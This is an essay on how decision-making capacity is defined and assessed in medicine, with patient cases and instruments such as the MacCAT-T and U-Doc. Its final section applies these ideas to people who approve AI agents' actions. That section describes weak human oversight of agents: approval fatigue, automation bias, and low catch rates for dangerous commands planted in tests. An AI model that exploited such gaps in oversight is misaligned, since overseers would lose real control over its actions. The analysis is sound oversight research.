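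In one experiment, Toomey and colleagues had Americans read about a character whose mental abilities had declined so far that he would fail most standard tests of capacity. Most participants still wanted doctors to follow his wishes about treatment, and they tended to see him as still his true self. The researchers therefore ask why Hawkins looks beyond cognition only in patients who have the four abilities. They suggest it would be simpler to ask in every case whether a decision fits the person's true self.

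Hawkins's article contains material for an answer. She values the four abilities because people who lack them tend not to get what they want, so the cognitive requirements and her additions serve the same purpose. A true-self test would also bring back the problem of deciding whether Ms Dale's devotion to thinness is really hers, which Hawkins avoids by asking whether Ms Dale has a realistic chance of a life she would find good. The experiments show what people think about respecting a patient's wishes, which may differ from what they think about his capacity.

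Emily Largent's commentary *Capacity, Disability, and Hedonic Adaptation* (2024) raises a harder case. In 1973 an explosion burned 65% of Dax Cowart's body. He repeatedly asked to be allowed to die because of the pain and because he did not want to live blind and disabled. A psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but members of his medical team doubted it and treated him against his will for months, an experience he later called "pure hell". He lost his sight and much of the use of his hands. He went through depression and attempted suicide, but he also became a lawyer and married.

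Hawkins's conditions could have taken the decision away from Cowart. He had just suffered a catastrophe, so he would meet the group condition if researchers showed that such shock makes serious mistakes more likely. Assessors might also have predicted that he would come to value his life, because people often adapt to disability better than they expect. They would have been partly right, since he later said that he enjoyed his life. But he also continued to insist that his doctors should have respected his refusal. Hawkins asks how a patient will come to view a decision and its consequences, but Cowart's view of the forced treatment differed from his view of the life that followed.

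## How emotion and values can be assessed, and the risks

The people treating Dax Cowart disagreed about his capacity. If assessors also had to judge emotion and values without a reliable method, they would have more to disagree about.

In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) identified 23 published instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, to see whether any would suit requests for assisted suicide, in which a doctor or someone else helps a person to die but the person takes the final step. Most of the instruments are based on the four abilities but test them in different ways. For appreciation, some test whether the patient accepts that she is ill and that treatment might help, while others test whether she can foresee what her decision will lead to. A good score for appreciation may therefore mean different things on different instruments.

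Six instruments covered all four abilities and could be applied to the decision a patient actually faces. The researchers examined five of them because they could not obtain the sixth.

| Instrument | What it covers besides the four abilities | Designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of Capacity to Consent to Treatment (ACCT) | Values and social circumstances | Many treatment decisions |
| Bedside Capacity Assessment Tool | Whether the patient's reasons fit her values | Many treatment decisions, but not complex cases |
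| Competency Interview Schedule | Whether she feels pressured or coerced | Electroconvulsive therapy |
| MacCAT-T | Nothing | Many treatment decisions |
| U-Doc | Values, life history, emotions, pressure from inside and outside | Treatment decisions under Swiss law |

The evidence for most of the 23 tools is limited. Their developers usually report how far two raters agree, but often little else about reliability. To show that a tool is valid, they have often compared it with experts' opinions or with the Mini-Mental State Examination, which is not a test of capacity.

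### Asking Mrs Lund what matters to her

The psychologist Jennifer Moye and her colleagues published the ACCT in 2007. It gives the assessor set questions to adapt to the case, such as whether the patient doubts that the treatment will work or worries about the doctors' intentions. The assessor also uses visual aids to explore the patient's values and social situation. The visual aids could help people who find it hard to explain themselves. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* notes that the MacCAT-T depends heavily on verbal ability, which may put people with dementia at a disadvantage.

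An assessor might ask Mrs Lund, the depressed widow with a bowel tumour, what she values. If she says that she looks forward to her sister's visits, the assessor can ask how this fits with refusing an operation that would probably let the visits continue. But if she says that nothing matters to her, her refusal is consistent with that answer. Comparing a patient's choice with her values can reveal a conflict, but it does not show what to conclude if she has no values.

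The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019) require a patient to have "evaluative ability", meaning that she can give the situation a personal meaning in the light of her options, and state that depression typically affects this ability. According to a footnote, the Swiss criteria largely correspond to the American ones, but evaluative ability requires more than appreciation. Mrs Lund accepts that she has a tumour and that surgery could cure her, but she gives neither fact any personal meaning.

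The guidelines recommend a form called the U-Doc, which has twelve criteria in three groups. In the English version, University Hospital Basel's *Decision-making capacity evaluation* (2018), the assessor marks each criterion as unaffected, impaired or unclear. One assessor might mark Mrs Lund like this:

| Group | Criterion | Mrs Lund |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Understands the information | Unaffected |
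| | Can describe effects on everyday life | Impaired: she names none |
| | Accepts the disorder | Unaffected |
| | Accepts that treatment might help | Unaffected |
| Giving meaning | Relates the decision to her own values | Impaired: she says nothing matters |
| | Sees it in the context of her life | Unaffected: she connects it with her husband's death |
| | Weighs reasons in proportion | Unclear: she compares the options only briefly |
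| | Is emotionally involved | Impaired: neither prospect moves her |
| Deciding | Makes and states a choice | Unaffected |
| | Explains it coherently | Unaffected |
| | Can resist inner impulses | Unclear |
| | Can resist outside influence | Unaffected |

The assessor then grades each group, from unaffected to strongly impaired, and asks whether the impaired abilities are relevant to this decision, whether the impairments are significant, and whether intact abilities make up for them. The Swiss Academy allows intact abilities to offset a mild impairment but not a severe one. If the assessor grades "giving meaning" as strongly impaired, Mrs Lund lacks capacity, as long as Swiss law recognizes the cause, such as a mental disorder.

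An assessor using the U-Doc can therefore take the decision away from a patient who would probably keep it after a MacCAT-T interview. But a second assessor could hear the same answers, grade the group as moderately impaired, decide that her clear understanding makes up for it, and let her refuse. The form has no rule for telling "moderately" from "strongly" impaired, and Mrs Lund's result may depend on which grade the assessor chooses.

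Some of the criteria also leave room for the assessor's own views. The form requires "an appropriate affect intensity", which Ms Orr, the calm autistic woman with the moths, might fail even though she relates her decision to her values better than most people could. It also defines giving meaning as the ability to give the decision "personal and adequate significance". Ms Dale, who has had anorexia since she was 13, gives weight gain personal significance, but whether that significance is adequate depends on what the assessor thinks of thinness. The guidelines forbid a finding of incapacity merely because a decision is unexpected, but an assessor could reach the same finding by calling the significance inadequate.

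The Swiss Academy describes the U-Doc as a set of criteria for justifying a finding of incapacity, and does not claim that the form measures anything. It describes the finding itself as a value judgment by the assessor. Assessors must write down their reasons, and patients may read and comment on them and ask for a second opinion. Assessors also sign a statement that they have no "substantial personal bias", and anyone who has one should leave the assessment to somebody else. People are often unaware of their biases, so the signature is weak protection. The written reasons are more useful because they give a patient something specific to dispute.

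### Questionnaires about controlling emotion

An interview reveals little about whether a patient could resist an inner impulse. This ability is one of the U-Doc's criteria and is close to what Gough's non-tyranny condition requires. Psychologists have questionnaires on emotion regulation, meaning how people influence their emotions and what they do because of them. In the Difficulties in Emotion Regulation Scale, which Kim Gratz and Lizabeth Roemer published in 2004, people rate how often statements apply to them. Some statements are about losing control of one's behaviour when upset, and others are about believing that nothing will make one feel better.

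Such a questionnaire could give an assessor indirect evidence. If a woman refuses admission during a suicidal crisis and reports often losing control when upset, her doctor has a reason to find out what happened in earlier crises and to ask her again when she is calmer. But the questions are about how she usually reacts, while capacity concerns one decision at one time. No score marks the point at which someone becomes unable to resist a feeling, and a patient who knows what the questionnaire is for can tailor her answers. Mrs Lund might score well on it, since someone who has stopped caring may seldom feel out of control.

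### Requests for help to die

Doctors ordinarily assess capacity only if something makes them doubt it. Kupsch and colleagues explain that many authors want doctors to check it in advance when someone asks for assisted suicide. A flawed test would then affect far more of the people who ask.

They concluded that none of the five instruments suits these requests without changes. All five assume that the patient is ill and has a treatment to accept or refuse. Some countries allow assisted suicide for people who are not ill, and some old people ask for it because they do not want to go on living. It makes no sense to ask such a person whether she accepts her diagnosis. The U-Doc is the easiest to adapt, because some of its items can apply to decisions unrelated to treatment.

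An assessor would also want to know whether the wish to die is stable. Kupsch and colleagues compared the situation each instrument was designed for, the people it suits, what it covers beyond the four abilities, and whether it addresses the assessor's biases, but they did not compare how the instruments deal with stability. The U-Doc mentions upholding a decision and lets the assessor recommend a later reassessment, but a single interview can't show that a wish will last.

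For these requests, the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences tells assessors to check with particular care whether a mental illness has impaired the patient's abilities, and to find out whether she has a realistic view of her prognosis and of how much treatment or other support could help. The second check resembles Halpern's test of whether evidence can still affect what a patient expects. It would identify a man who is wrongly certain that nothing can relieve his pain, but not one who knows that something could and doesn't care. Since 2006, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court has required a detailed psychiatric opinion if the patient has a mental illness.

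Spain legalized euthanasia in 2021 and requires a commission to review each case beforehand. In *The role of the ethics expert in Spanish legislation on euthanasia*, Ramos-Pozón (2025) reports 651 deaths under the law, most often of people with cancer or neurological diseases. Ramos-Pozón argues that the MacCAT-T is not enough when the person requesting euthanasia has a mental illness, and that assessors should also explore the person's life story, beliefs and feelings in a narrative interview, starting from the assumption that what the person says makes sense. Ramos-Pozón also recommends that the commissions include experts in ethics.

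A life story can show that a wish to die follows from convictions held for decades. But as Ratcliffe observed, someone who cannot conceive of her life improving may also have good arguments for ending it, and could presumably tell a coherent story. The proposal rests on ethical theory, so it does not establish whether two interviewers who heard the same story would reach the same conclusion.

Two assessors might well differ if one of them opposed assisted suicide. Kupsch and colleagues cite surveys of forensic psychiatrists and other doctors suggesting that assessors' moral views can influence how much ability they require. Of the five instruments, only the U-Doc asks assessors to consider this influence.

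### Nothing to check a verdict against

Researchers can check a new scan for cancer against biopsies, but for capacity they can only compare one opinion with another. *The Effects of Brain Tumours upon Medical Decision-Making Capacity* notes that even the structured tools rely on a clinician's subjective appraisal.

Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, did this with 195 people newly admitted to a Swiss medical ward. Thirty-eight were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment and plainly could not consent. A senior psychiatrist found that 14 of the other 157 lacked capacity. The researchers compared these findings with the results of a questionnaire and with the judgments of experienced clinicians on the ward. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of patients:

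| | Of the 14 the psychiatrist found incapable | Of the 143 the psychiatrist found capable |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire found incapable | 5 | 12 |
| Experienced clinicians found incapable | 8 | 5 |

The questionnaire identified only 36% of the patients whom the psychiatrist found incapable, and the clinicians identified 57%. Raw agreement looks high, at 87% for the questionnaire and 93% for the clinicians, because nearly everyone had capacity by any method. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.25 for the questionnaire and 0.55 for the clinicians. The questionnaire's kappa is close to the 0.23 that Elzakkers and colleagues found between psychiatrists and the MacCAT-T in anorexia.

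The conclusion that the questionnaire missed nine patients assumes that the psychiatrist was right. If the questionnaire was right instead, the psychiatrist found only 5 of 17 incapable patients, or 29%. The figures cannot show which was right, so the choice depends on what a good assessment involves. One reason to trust the psychiatrist more is the Swiss Academy's warning that questionnaires built on invented cases, of which it gives this one as an example, may have little to do with the decision a patient actually faces.

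A scale for evaluative ability would have a worse problem. Suppose it rated 20 depressed patients incapable, while psychiatrists who rely on the four abilities judged them all capable. Charland would have said that the old tests had missed these patients, while Appelbaum might call the new ratings false alarms. If the developers instead chose psychiatrists who already believe that indifference removes capacity, the scale's ratings might match theirs very well, but only because both rested on that assumption.

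Researchers can test a scale without relying on anyone's verdict about a patient's capacity. They can check whether patients give the same answers a week later, and whether two assessors who watch the same interview give the same marks. A scale would be useless if it failed these checks. Passing them would show that it measures something, but people would still have to decide whether a patient who lacks that thing should lose the right to refuse an operation.

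### What assessors do with discretion

After Norway made lack of capacity a condition for most involuntary psychiatric care, clinicians had a good deal of freedom in how they assessed it. Jorem and colleagues first interviewed 44 people in 2018, and interviewed 21 of them again in 2022–23. Hardly anyone used a validated tool. Some clinicians applied the four abilities without first explaining what they thought was wrong, or without telling patients they were being assessed. Some seemed to judge appreciation by whether the patient agreed with the doctor. Several said they now spent less time assessing capacity, and some thought assessors gave fewer reasons for their conclusions.

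Interviewees said it had also gradually become easier to find patients with mania incapable, because clinicians feared what would happen if these patients went untreated. The law still required that a patient "obviously" lack capacity. In November 2024 the government proposed changing "obviously" to "most likely" and letting assessors consider the consequences of the patient's choice, which would bring the law into line with what clinicians were already doing.

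These are interviewees' own accounts, and the researchers did not watch any assessments. Some of the changes may have been improvements. One psychologist said that experience made it easier to have a good conversation instead of worrying about asking the right questions, and such a conversation is probably the best way to learn what a patient values. But some patients had learned to "appear competent" for a while, and busy clinicians had little time to see past this. Without a record of the reasoning, nobody reviewing a case can tell whether the assessor showed good judgment or took a shortcut.

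Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025), in *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, describe a less visible kind of discretion, which is how far assessors believe what a person tells them about their own thinking. Prejudices about disability, race or sex can affect whom they believe. One of their English cases concerns Anna, a 46-year-old woman with diabetes, a mild learning disability and a suspected personality disorder. She wanted to leave a care home and had written a plan for the support she would need. A psychiatrist found that she lacked capacity, partly because of her "extreme egocentricity and rigidity". Someone without a diagnosis would hardly have been assessed for being stubborn.

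Tests of emotion and values would give assessors more room to disbelieve what people say about themselves. In another case, a man called Peter said that his girlfriend had the right to refuse sex and that he would respect this. The psychiatrist thought he was too impulsive to do so. An assessor who asks whether a person can resist a desire has to consider that the person may be wrong about himself, as Peter may have been. But then nothing the person says can show that he has capacity. Some women with anorexia have gone through treatment they found distressing to prove that they had capacity to refuse it later, and the courts still found that they lacked it.

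Asking about values can also make a person more credible. CA, a pregnant autistic woman, wanted a vaginal birth partly because she was afraid of hospitals, a fear related to genital mutilation and abdominal cutting in her childhood. The court was told that she had little understanding of "the realities of childbirth" and that she ignored what she did not want to hear. An assessor who first asked what mattered to her, and why, might have understood her refusal as a response to her past. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra chose these cases to illustrate an argument, and they do not claim that the doctors' worries were unfounded.

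Under English law, assessors and courts define the decision a person is assessed on, which gives the assessor power before the interview begins. For a pregnant woman known as R, the decision was whether to deliver her baby early by caesarean section, rather than how she wanted to give birth, so she had to weigh information about caesareans. Asking about her values in the interview would have helped her only if the assessor had let her answers change how the decision was defined.

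### Judging values openly

In *The values and rules of capacity assessments*, the philosopher Binesh Hass argues that capacity assessments cannot be neutral about values. People adopt rules for assessing capacity because they think the rules will achieve something worthwhile. A rule requiring assessors to ignore a patient's values reflects a judgment about how much those values should count.

Hass finds the same problem in Scott Kim's test, which counts acting out of character as a warning sign. This assumes that consistency is good, but nearly dying may give someone excellent reasons to abandon the values that led to it. Hass describes patients with alcohol use disorder who are admitted with seizures month after month and refuse rehabilitation each time. If one of them finally accepted, an assessor looking for inconsistency would doubt a decision that was much better than his earlier refusals.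 The assessor would also see no problem with a patient whose lifelong depression leads him to refuse treatment for a curable cancer, since his despair is consistent with everything else he thinks. Hass thinks assessors should ask openly whether a patient is making a serious prudential mistake.

Hass is right that every test depends on values, but some tests leave much more to the assessor's values than others. The rules of football reflect a view of what makes a good game, but a referee can apply them without deciding which team deserves to win. Similarly, a doctor can check whether a patient understands her diagnosis without taking a view on what she should choose, but has to use their own values to judge whether her refusal is a mistake. When assessors already judge values and hide it behind words like "weigh", it is clearly better for them to do so openly. But openness is a poor reason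 to have them judge values in cases where they now do not.

Hermann and colleagues prefer flexibility to any fixed rule about emotions or values, because such a rule would need endless exceptions. A lack of feeling, for example, might suggest incapacity after a brain injury but not in an autistic person. They think assessing emotion requires empathy and depends more on understanding patients than on measuring them. They also criticize researchers for turning the court rulings behind the four abilities into a standard framework that every new case had to fit.

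This describes the difficulty well, but the Norwegian interviews show how flexible judgment can go wrong in a busy ward with little training. Hermann and colleagues suggest some safeguards, including openly discussing the values behind a finding and seeking agreement among several people. The U-Doc, which Hermann helped to develop, puts part of this into practice. A hospital that adopted the flexibility without the written reasons and second opinions would expose its patients to the drawbacks of both approaches.

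### Giving up the single threshold

Other critics think the problem is forcing everything into one yes-or-no finding. Fogal and Schwan (2023), in *Ditching decision-making capacity*, compare two invented patients, Hansel and Gretel. Both refuse amputation of an infected toe, partly because paranoia makes them distrust their doctors. Their abilities are identical and their decisions equally complex. If the infection returns, it will almost certainly kill Hansel, who has other illnesses, but doctors could treat Gretel. Fogal and Schwan think doctors should overrule Hansel but not Gretel.

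A fixed threshold cannot give that result, because the two patients have the same abilities. A sliding scale can, but only by classing Hansel as lacking capacity and Gretel as having it. If capacity is supposed to show whether a decision is autonomous, that classification is wrong, since Hansel governs himself just as well as Gretel does. His doctors would in fact be overruling a partly autonomous decision in order to save his life. Fogal and Schwan accept that this is sometimes right, but want doctors to admit that they are doing it. They propose replacing capacity with a better measure of how autonomous a patient is, which doctors would consider alongside everything else at stake.

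In an earlier paper, *Why Decision-making Capacity Matters*, Schwan explains that a single threshold hides two kinds of respect for autonomy. One is making sure that people's lives go as their deepest commitments require, and the other is letting them control what is theirs to control. These can conflict. Hugo is on a low-carbohydrate diet, but when a friend offers to fetch his lunch, he asks for a large sandwich instead of a salad. The sandwich goes against his commitment, but his lunch is his to control. Chris, a Christian Scientist, arrives at a hospital unconscious and needing blood. He can't make the decision, but his commitments still count against a transfusion. Schwan thinks that capacity matters because the two concerns usually coincide when a patient has it, but that it is a bad gatekeeper because they sometimes don't.

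This suits Mrs Lund. Instead of calling her capable or incapable, a psychiatrist could report that she understands her situation well, cares about nothing at present, and would probably be cured by an operation. If the surgeons could safely wait a few weeks, the obvious plan would be to treat her depression and ask her again. But doctors can already do this, and if she still refused, somebody would have to decide whether to operate by weighing her autonomy against her life. That person would have more power than an assessor has now. A threshold is crude, but a patient who passes it does not have to persuade anyone that her reasons are good enough. Fogal and Schwan write about what is ethically right and leave open how the law would have to change.

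*Irrational People Have Rights Too* (Appel, 2026) builds on their criticism and points out that the law does not demand such rational thinking for high-stakes social and economic decisions. Some patients have held strong preferences for years but can't explain them in a way that satisfies a doctor. Appel would follow a patient's values if they are known, and otherwise the patient's consistent preferences. This would help someone who has always refused surgery but cannot say why. It would be less useful for Mrs Lund if her values before she became depressed conflicted with what she has consistently said since, because an assessor would still have to decide which to follow.

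### Abolishing the tests

Some disability-rights advocates reject capacity tests altogether. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that no assessment of a person's mental abilities can justify taking legal capacity away. It objected that states apply such tests to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that the tests assume assessors can accurately judge how someone's mind works. The committee said governments should support people in making their own decisions instead of appointing others to decide for them.

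The first objection applies to English law, under which people can lack capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind causes their inability to decide. Someone who decides equally badly for any other reason keeps the right to do so. The second objection applies especially to emotion and values, because an assessor can check whether a patient remembers the risks of an operation but has much less evidence for judging whether she could resist a desire or whether a value is really hers. If the committee is right about the existing tests, adding questions about emotion and values would make them worse.

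Support would often be the best response anyway. Mrs Lund might change her mind after treatment for depression, or if her sister came to stay. But the committee's position is harder to apply when support fails or a person cannot express any wish. The committee says others should then follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. These may conflict, as they would if Mrs Lund had always wanted to live but now asked to be left alone. Someone would still have to decide which desire was more authentically hers, and without a formal test she might have no clear finding to challenge.

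A court can also give great weight to a person's wishes after finding that he lacks capacity. Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra cite the case of Mr B, who did not want doctors to amputate his leg. Mr Justice Jackson found that the operation was not in Mr B's best interests, and said that wishes and values matter as much to people with a mental disability as to anyone else. But the Mental Capacity Act only requires decision-makers to consider such wishes, so another judge could have listened to Mr B just as carefully and still authorized the amputation.

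## Which definition suits people who authorize AI actions

Mr B's wishes counted for so much because the leg was his. People who approve AI systems' actions are often deciding about things that belong to someone else. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, and it may ask an employee for permission before changing a company's records. If the employee approves something disastrous, the company's customers may suffer more than he does.

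Sometimes the usual rules apply unchanged. If Mrs Lund told an AI agent to cancel her operation, her doctors would have to ask whether she had the capacity to refuse surgery, just as they would if she had called the hospital herself. The rules need rethinking when someone approves an action as part of a job, or when the action mainly affects other people.

There is then much less reason for inclusivity. Adults need the freedom to make poor choices about their own lives, but that doesn't extend to approving deletions from a customer database. An airline can ground a pilot who has not slept without suggesting that she can't run her own life. Wrongly stopping an employee from approving something also harms him far less than wrongly overruling a patient harms the patient. The only limit is practical, since a standard that hardly anyone could meet would leave too few people to do the job.

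Value neutrality also applies less strongly. It stops doctors from imposing the majority's idea of a good life, but a company can fairly expect an employee to protect customers' privacy even if he thinks privacy is worthless. The company can only ask for the values that the work requires, so his religion and politics remain his own business. Diagnostic neutrality applies almost unchanged, because a diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone can't check a deletion, just as it doesn't show that a patient lacks the capacity to refuse an operation.

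The rationale for decision relativity still applies in full, because ability varies with the task and the time. Someone who can safely let an agent rename files may not know enough to approve a payment, and may check requests carefully in the morning but not in the evening.

### What the law and researchers ask of overseers

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Under *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, organizations that use the systems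 must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. "Competence" here means skill at the job, not decision-making capacity.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. An agent that tidies a customer database may not count as high-risk, in which case these articles will never cover the person who approves its requests.

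Being aware of automation bias resembles appreciation, because an overseer has to accept that a general fact about people applies to her. But she may know that she trusts the machine too much and still do it, like the Iowa patients who worked out which decks lost money and kept choosing from them. Laux and Ruschemeier write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act also divides the work of preventing automation bias unevenly between providers and the organizations that use their systems.

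Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask for more than knowledge and authority. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power means that she can really change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
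- Self-control means that she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe sleep deprivation can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risks, while taking other people's interests into account.

Someone who meets every condition except the last, fitting intentions, is morally responsible for what happens but may still be a bad overseer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He understands the system and controls both it and himself. Little in the AI Act corresponds directly to fitting intentions, because the Act regulates what people do rather than what they want. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making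 the work more motivating could encourage such intentions, but acknowledges that this may not help with people who have conflicting interests.

### How readily people approve

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

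About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. The drop looks like fatigue, but those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. The testers may also have taken less care than they would at work, because they were in a test environment and not working on their own projects. Anthropic was using the results to argue for replacing most manual approvals with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly.

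Even with these reservations, the result is a problem for anyone who thinks the four abilities are enough. Most of the testers would presumably have recognized the danger if someone had asked them about the command, so they had the ability to understand it but didn't use it.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of its agent's plans and 3% of the agent's requests for permission. One explanation is that a plan describes what will happen, whereas a request may show only a line of code. Another is that plans are partly a matter of taste, so people have more to disagree with.

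There is other evidence that requests give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31 the request did not make clear what approving it would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorizes whatever code the script contains. These are all reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works well.

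A long record of approvals is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users gave it more freedom. Some of that trust may be well founded, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) concludes that relying on users to approve each action creates a high risk that they will ignore warnings or grant too much permission.

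### One deletion, five definitions

Neither the AI Act, Sterz and colleagues nor these studies of approval apply the criteria for decision-making capacity to people who authorize AI actions. Whether they suit such people is therefore a matter of argument, which an invented employee, Mr Kerr, can illustrate.

It is seven in the evening, and Mr Kerr has been at work for eleven hours. An AI agent is cleaning up his company's customer database, and he has already approved 60 of its requests. The next request is to permanently delete 40,000 records listed as duplicates. A few hundred of them are not duplicates and belong to customers who are still waiting for refunds. He would see this if he opened the list, but his manager wants the job finished tonight, and he approves the request after two seconds.

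| Definition of capacity | What it would ask about Mr Kerr | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Four abilities | Can he explain what the deletion would do, accept that the agent could be wrong this time, compare deleting with waiting, and give a clear answer? | Whether he did any of this before he approved |
| Felt significance | Does losing customers' records mean anything to him? | Whether he knows that some customers are waiting for refunds |
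| Own values | Does approving fit what he cares about? | Whether he cares about what the job requires |
| Power to resist pressure | Could he refuse, although he is tired and his manager is waiting? | Whether he would see any reason to refuse |
| Tracking of interests | Is he likely to protect the people whom the deletion affects? | Why he fails to, if he does |

Mr Kerr would probably pass a MacCAT-T interview, because the questions would make him use the four abilities, which he doesn't have to do to click an approval button. The company could make approval more like the interview by asking him to state how many of the records have open claims and whether anyone could restore them. Answering such questions 60 times a day would soon become intolerable, so the company would have to keep them for actions that nobody can undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that requests with irreversible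 consequences could carry stronger warnings or require a second confirmation.

Felt significance matters less for people who authorize AI actions than it does for patients. Unlike the creature without emotions in Charland's argument, Mr Kerr has a basis for choosing, because he wants to go home, but that reason has nothing to do with the customers. He doesn't need to feel anything for them to protect them. Ms Orr might check every record because she likes accuracy, and she would protect the customers better than a colleague who felt terrible about lost refunds but never opened the list.

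The demand that Mr Kerr act on his own values might seem more important when an AI system could influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The risk to value judgments was severe when a user systematically left moral questions to the AI, which occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

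These ratings measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which a user had made value judgments that didn't reflect their own values, but they could have detected one only if the user said so in the same conversation, and people may not notice when it happens. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. None of this concerns people approving an agent's requests, and the low figure for software gives little reason to think that technical work often changes people's values.

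Authenticity is a strange thing to require of an employee. If Mr Kerr privately thinks that refunds are a waste of money, he should still follow the company's refund policy, even though it doesn't reflect his own values. But his job does require him to judge independently of the agent. If he thinks the records are worthless only because the agent has listed them for deletion, asking him adds no protection. As a possible safeguard, Sterz and colleagues mention showing people the system's output only after they have made up their own minds. Mr Kerr could look through a sample of records and decide which to keep before he saw the agent's list.

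A definition based on resisting pressure comes closer to describing what went wrong. But Gough's non-tyranny condition is too narrow for Mr Kerr because it covers only one affective state at a time. He could perhaps resist his tiredness, his wish to please his manager or his trust in the agent on its own, but not all three together at the end of a long day. The company may also be adding to the pressure. Sterz and colleagues point out that overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system may fail to override it when they should. If Mr Kerr has to justify every refusal but no approvals, approving is always easier.

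An overseer who has no real choice may also stop feeling responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one.

Hawkins's definition, the ability to look after one's own interests, needs the most change. Approving the deletion might serve Mr Kerr's interests, since he gets home and his manager is pleased, so the definition would have to refer to the interests of the customers and the company instead. It would then avoid two of the difficulties it has in medicine. Assessors often can't agree on whether a patient's refusal is a mistake, but a company can decide in advance that nobody may delete a record with an open claim. The company can also test Mr Kerr himself, by planting a few faulty requests among the real ones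 and counting how many he catches, instead of relying on how often people with his diagnosis go wrong. But the company might save money if some refund claims disappeared, so somebody has to decide whether its interests or its customers' come first.

### A cognitive minimum or more

There is a good case for requiring only that people who authorize AI actions understand each action, accept that its risks are real, and can compare the alternatives. An employer can check this without prying into anyone's feelings or values. Wider criteria would also be easy to abuse. A manager who could remove people for having the wrong attitude might first remove the employee who refuses too many requests, even though that employee may be the most careful person on the team. If a request doesn't show what an action would do, the employer should improve the request before testing the person who answers it.

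The argument for requiring more than understanding is that understanding did not protect the customers. Mr Kerr could have understood the deletion, and Anthropic's testers could presumably have understood the dangerous command. Mr Kerr keeps the right to run his own life if his company asks someone else to approve the deletion, so Appelbaum's reason for wanting narrow criteria doesn't apply.

It also makes sense to demand more of Mr Kerr as the possible harm grows. The sliding scale treats consenting and refusing differently, which critics dislike, but this does little harm here. If he refuses, the records stay where they are and a colleague can look at them in the morning, whereas nobody can reverse an approval. The argument fails when delay is dangerous, for example when an agent asks permission to shut off a leaking gas supply.

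I think the case for adding criteria is stronger, but it supports only some of them. Self-control and fitting intentions, as Sterz and colleagues define them, directly affect whether an approval protects anyone. An employer can judge them partly from facts that don't require a theory of the true self, such as how long someone has been on shift, how many requests he has already answered, whether he gains from a quick approval and whether earlier refusals got him into trouble. Strong feelings and authentic values add little that the job needs.

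It would be better to call this standard something other than "decision-making capacity". If Mr Kerr fails it at seven in the evening, he is too tired to approve the deletion but may still be able to refuse an operation that night. Using the same term for both could lead an employer to treat his right to run his own life as proof that he is fit to approve the deletion, or a doctor to treat a poor record at work as a reason to doubt his refusal of surgery.
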